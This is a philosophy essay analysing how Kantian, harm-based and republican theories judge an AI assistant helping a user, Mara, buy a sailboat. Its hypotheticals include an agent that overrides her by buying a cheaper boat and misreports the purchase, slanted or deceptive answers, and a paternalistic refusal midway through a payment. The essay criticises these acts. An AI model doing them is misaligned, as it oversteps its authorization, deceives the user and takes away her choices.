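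If a legislature treated assistants as common carriers, it would still have to say which refusals were legitimate. A highway authority may set a speed limit or close a cracked bridge, but it doesn't judge whether drivers' trips are wise. By the same reasoning, a provider could charge Mara its usual price and refuse to help her forge a boat's registration papers, but it couldn't turn her away because its managers thought solo sailing was foolish.

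## One request under four arrangements

Mara has found her boat, a 32-foot sloop priced at $30,000. She wants to buy it with her savings and sail it alone, and she asks an assistant for help. The assistant may be a model on her own laptop, a hosted chat service that can only answer her, a hosted agent that she has authorized to pay from her bank account, or the assistant her employer supplies for work, which she uses at lunchtime because it is already open on her screen.

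Whichever it is, the assistant could refuse, or warn her about the voyage and then help. It could slant what it tells her, by making up facts or picking true ones that will put her off. Or it could override her by paying $20,000 for a smaller sloop that is fit only for coastal sailing, keeping the other $10,000 in her savings account for emergencies, and reporting only that the purchase has gone through. In this example, the people behind the assistant mean well and the smaller boat is good value.

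The table shows roughly how a Kantian who follows Ripstein would judge these cases. An assistant can't wrong anyone, so "wrong" in the table means that the assistant's maker, its provider or Mara's employer wrongs her through it.

| | Refuses | Warns | Slants | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on her own laptop | No wrong; her tool has a limit | No wrong | No wrong, unless the maker vouched for its answers | Wrong if someone built it in or was careless; otherwise bad luck |
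| Hosted chat service | No wrong, unless the provider promised this help | No wrong | Wrong if it breaks a promise or gets her to part with something of hers | Can't happen, because it can't reach her money |
| Hosted agent with bank access | No wrong before it starts; may be a wrong halfway through | No wrong | Wrong when it misreports what it did with her money | Wrong, even if she is better off |
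| Employer's assistant | No wrong where the purchase is private | No wrong | As for chat; also wrong if it misstates her pay or leave | Wrong if the money is hers, but not if it is the firm's |

### Refusing and warning

When an assistant refuses Mara's request, she usually keeps her money and is denied only the work of someone else's computers. Her employer does not have to let her shop for a boat on the company's system. If it has forbidden private use, she is the one using another's means without permission.

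An agent that has already started is in a different position. Suppose it has paid a $3,000 deposit, which she will lose unless the seller gets the balance by Friday. On Friday afternoon the provider decides that solo sailing is too dangerous and stops the purchase. The provider took charge of her affairs and now leaves her worse off than if it had never begun, which looks like misfeasance. It should at least have told her in time for her to pay the seller herself. Pretending that the payment was on its way would have been worse, because she would have had no reason to step in.

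Some complaints about a refusal are fair but hard to enforce. The provider might stop in good time, with the deposit safe, but after Mara has spent three weeks preparing papers in the format its agent wanted. Kant discusses claims like this as matters of equity. His example is a servant who is paid at the end of the year in coin that has lost much of its value. If the contract didn't cover this, the servant has a grievance, but a judge has no definite terms for working out what he should get. Mara's claim for her three weeks is probably similar, unless the provider's terms cover it.

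Warnings are an easier case because they leave the decision with Mara, even if they are tedious or mistaken. But an assistant can do more than warn her. Varden (2010), in *A Kantian Conception of Free Speech*, distinguishes mere speech from a real threat, which announces a wrong that the speaker intends to commit. "Buy that sloop and we will keep your deposit" is a threat. Varden also distinguishes the meaning of words from the physical effects of sound, so an alarm that kept Mara awake all night could wrong her regardless of its message. And if the assistant falsely told the seller that she had sunk two boats, it would damage her reputation, which Kant counts as something that belongs to her.

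### When slanting violates a right

Kant says at 6:238 that people may tell others things, "whether truly and honestly, or untruly and dishonestly", because the hearers decide whether to believe them. Varden (2010) explains why this follows from the innate right. Other people have no enforceable right to the truth from Mara, because that would give them a right to information that is hers. So she has no such right against them either. If a neighbour falsely tells her that the sloop's keel is cracked, hoping to keep her ashore, she still has her money and can ask a surveyor.

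Varden recognizes two exceptions, defamation and lies told in negotiating a contract, in which a lie by itself wrongs another person. A seller who hides the fact that his land is a swamp, for example, gets the buyer's money without her real consent, which Varden compares to stealing. A provider could do the same to Mara by selling her an impartial comparison of boats after setting its assistant to underrate every boat fit for the open sea. She would have paid for something the provider never meant to supply. If the service were free and had promised her nothing, she could not complain on that ground.

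She might still lose something by relying on it. If a slanted answer only dissuades her from buying the sloop, she keeps her $30,000 and can buy it tomorrow. But if the assistant hides a report of rot in the smaller boat and she pays $20,000 for that boat, she has parted with money that was hers. In Varden's example, someone asks the way to the library, and a man gives her false directions as a joke. The directions take her through a dangerous part of town, where somebody attacks her. The joker is partly responsible because he supplied the information she acted on.

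Varden says this while still denying that a lie as such violates a right, so being answerable for a lie's consequences is not quite the same as having wronged someone by telling it. To say that hiding the rot violates Mara's rights, a Kantian has to add that she never agreed to spend her money on a rotten boat. *The Place of Reliance in Fraud* makes a related claim about the common law, that fraud is wrong because it interferes with a person's interest in making certain kinds of decisions free of other people's misinformation, not because it causes economic loss. On that account, even a slant that saved Mara money could be a fraud if she relied on it. We would still have to say which decisions the interest covers.

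Wood (2011), in *Kant and the right to lie reviewed essay*, offers one way to draw the line. He points out that Kant uses "lie" in its legal sense only for an untruth that violates a duty of right, and that an untruth does so only if the speaker has made a declaration. A declaration is a statement that others are authorized to rely on, such as testimony under oath or a warranty in a contract. Wood thinks a false declaration can take away property, and also a choice that is the hearer's to make.

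An agent's report about Mara's account seems to be a declaration. She authorized the agent to pay people for her, and she can't supervise it if it reports paying for one boat when it paid for another. A chatbot's remark that solo sailing is lonely isn't a declaration. If she pays for a comparison of boats, the comparison falls between the two, and much depends on how the provider describes the service. If the provider warns her that answers may contain mistakes, she knows to check them, but she hasn't been told that the provider will mislead her on purpose.

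Wright (2019), in *The Duty of Veracity*, would go further and place an enforceable duty of truthfulness on experts. Wright models the case for this duty on Kant's argument that freedom requires people to be able to own things. Someone who wants to build a house needs materials that are securely hers, but she also needs to know whether her site is in a flood plain. If surveyors could lie to her without wronging her, Wright argues, she could not rationally trust them and would know only what she could check for herself. Wright adds that laws are rightful only if everyone could consent to them, and that people can't give informed consent without some access to expert knowledge.

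This would cover assistants if people had to rely on their answers as they rely on a surveyor's. But Ebels-Duggan's doubt about whether freedom requires ownership at all would apply to this analogy with property too. Mara can also have a surveyor promise to be accurate, which gives her a contractual right without any new general duty. Wright's argument is stronger where nobody will make such a promise and she has no other way to check. Even then, Wright holds that the law must define a vague duty clearly before anyone may enforce it, so a legislature would have to specify which answers the duty covers. It could include reports on hulls and leave out opinions about solo sailing.

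The maker of a model that runs on Mara's laptop is in much the same position as the author of a guidebook, who can exaggerate the dangers of a harbour without violating his readers' rights, because he has only told them something. If the maker has warranted the model's answers, Mara has a complaint of right against the maker. Her employer's assistant can also exaggerate the waves without violating her rights. But if it tells her she has five days' leave when her contract gives her twenty, it is misleading her about something her employer owes her.

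Slanting can be unethical even when it violates nobody's right. Wood notes that Kant also treats intentional untruthfulness as a breach of a person's duty to herself, so people who design an assistant to deceive users for the users' own good may breach that duty. Kant goes further in a short essay on lying from philanthropy, also from 1797. As Varden reads the essay, a liar does wrong "in general" even if the lie wrongs no particular person, because people can't deal with one another by consent unless they can trust what others say. That is a serious criticism of a kindly provider, but it doesn't give Mara a claim of her own.

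### The $10,000 left in savings

A defender of the override might call it nonfeasance, because the agent only left the $10,000 unspent in Mara's account. This would be a good defence if the agent had stopped and told her that it would not buy the sloop. She would then have had all her money and could have telephoned the seller.

The agent spent $20,000 on a boat she had not chosen, and it kept her from deciding what to do with the rest because she thought the money was gone. Those two things make this an override, regardless of the amount left over. If the seller had dropped his price and the agent had bought the 32-foot sloop for $20,000, she would also have had $10,000 left, but the agent would have done what she asked and she would have every reason to be pleased.

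She may turn out to be better off with the smaller boat. Perhaps a storm hits the route she had planned, and the $10,000 pays for a new roof. On Ripstein's view, she still has the same complaint as the dentist's patient, because someone used what was hers for an end she had not adopted. She can forgive the provider or decide to keep the boat, but that decision is hers too. So even if she benefited, the provider has to tell her what happened and offer to restore the $20,000.

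With a chat service, the closest case is that the assistant fills in a payment form for the smaller boat and Mara signs it without looking. She makes the payment herself, so this is slanting, though it does get her to spend her money. In the employer's case, the answer depends on whose $30,000 it is. If Mara buys boats for a sailing school that employs her, the school may set its assistant to spend no more than $20,000 of the school's money, even if she thinks this foolish. If she is spending her own savings, her employer has no more say over them than a stranger does. It may discipline her for using the work assistant at lunchtime, but it may not do so by choosing which boat she buys.

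### Harm theorists and republicans

Mill would also reject the override, since it exercises power over Mara for her own good. He and the Kantian would disagree about what society may do afterwards. If she lost nothing, a harm theorist will find little to compensate and may think a court should not intervene. Edwards could still support a general ban on agents that redirect their users' money, just as he could support a ban on tampering with boats.

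The harm view also judges slanted answers differently. Suppose Mara has paid for an honest comparison. One slanted answer exaggerates the waves and keeps her at home, while another hides the rot in a hull. The Kantian says that both break the same promise. A harm theorist will think the second is far more serious and might not want the law to deal with the first at all. The harm theorist seems right about how bad each one is, and a Kantian can agree that the second does more damage.

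Kantians and Mill also differ on withholding information. If the assistant has the storm forecast and doesn't mention it, a Kantian will ask whether anyone had agreed to tell her. Mill allows in *On Liberty* that people can harm others by inaction, although he thinks society should be more cautious about compelling them to act. So he could more easily support a law requiring assistants to pass on urgent warnings of danger.

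Republicans would assess the arrangements before any of the four acts took place. On their view, a provider that could redirect Mara's payments at will and without penalty would dominate her even if every payment went where she wanted. They would ask whether she can quickly cut off its access and whether a court would hold it to account. They would worry least about the laptop, unless its maker can change the model remotely.

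Republicans would probably worry most about the employer. Suppose the work assistant asks her whether she is sure she will be back by Monday. The same question from a chat service wouldn't bother her, but coming from a system her manager can read, it might make her drop the subject. The Kantian finds no wrong here, because the employer hasn't touched her savings or threatened to do anything it has no right to do. The republican points out that she has changed her plans to please someone who controls her wages. This counts in favour of the republican view, and the table doesn't include a column for it.

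### What would settle the disagreements

Who has title to the assistant matters mostly for refusals and for changes to the assistant itself. Title depends on ordinary facts, such as who owns the computer and what the licence or subscription says, and on new legislation where existing law leaves the question open. Neither answer to the question of title would excuse the override.

Records of what Mara authorized and what the agent paid can usually show whose means the agent used. They can't settle the harder cases of slanting, which depend on whether a choice made without deception itself belongs to a person. Wood comes close to saying that it does, but he limits the point to declarations. Without that limit, the neighbour's story about the keel would be an enforceable wrong, and 6:238 would permit very little. Anyone who wants a wider right against deception needs to explain where it would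 stop.

A harm theorist would give more weight to facts about benefit than a Kantian would, as in the case of the rigger. The Kantian can reply with a version of the two dentists in which one agent persuades Mara to take the smaller boat and another deceives her. She would have the same boat and the same $10,000 either way, but a complaint only against the second agent. A harm theorist may answer that secret overrides make people less willing to trust their agents. To test that answer, we have to imagine that nobody ever finds out about the override, as in the case of the nap.

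A provider might also plead an emergency. Kant considers a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself. Kant thinks no court could usefully punish the man, who fears certain drowning more than a sentence that may never come, but denies that necessity makes the act lawful. A provider that diverts Mara's savings a week before she sails faces no threat to its survival, and it has time to telephone her.

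Mara's alternatives partly determine whether her dependence matters. If she can buy the sloop with a telephone call, switch to another assistant, or cancel the agent's access in a minute, even a republican has little reason to object to a refusal. If she can do none of these, Ripstein's argument about roads may give the Kantian a reason to object as well. But the republican and the Kantian would still disagree about power that nobody uses. The republican has to show why this power makes her unfree when it is only a power to withhold one's own things, and the Kantian has to explain why her silence at work should not trouble us.

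### If she wanted the boat for theft

Now suppose Mara tells the assistant that she wants the sloop to sail out at night and empty a fisherman's lobster pots. All three views would let the provider refuse. An earlier promise to help with voyages couldn't bind the provider to help with this one, because Mara has no right to take the lobsters and so can't authorize anyone to help her take them. A provider that knowingly planned the trip would join her in wronging the fisherman.

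Slanting is also easier to defend here. The assistant might tell Mara that the fisherman has already brought in his pots. Wood quotes a lecture in which Kant says that someone seized by the throat may give a false answer about where his money is, since the attacker means to misuse the truth. Kant is stricter in the essay on lying from philanthropy, where he says that someone who lies to a murderer about where his friend is hiding does no wrong to the murderer but does wrong in general, and must answer for the consequences. If the false answer sent Mara to another fisherman's pots, the provider might have to answer for that loss too. It would be safer to refuse and say nothing about the pots.

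Knowing that someone has a bad plan isn't enough to justify using force against them. Kant permits coercion that hinders a hindrance to freedom (6:231), so the fisherman may stop Mara from hauling up his pots. But when she buys the sloop, she hasn't yet interfered with anything of his, and she may change her mind. The agent can decline to make the payment, because declining takes nothing from her. Buying her a smaller sloop and hiding the other $10,000 would still wrong her, and it wouldn't protect the fisherman, because the smaller sloop can reach his pots too.
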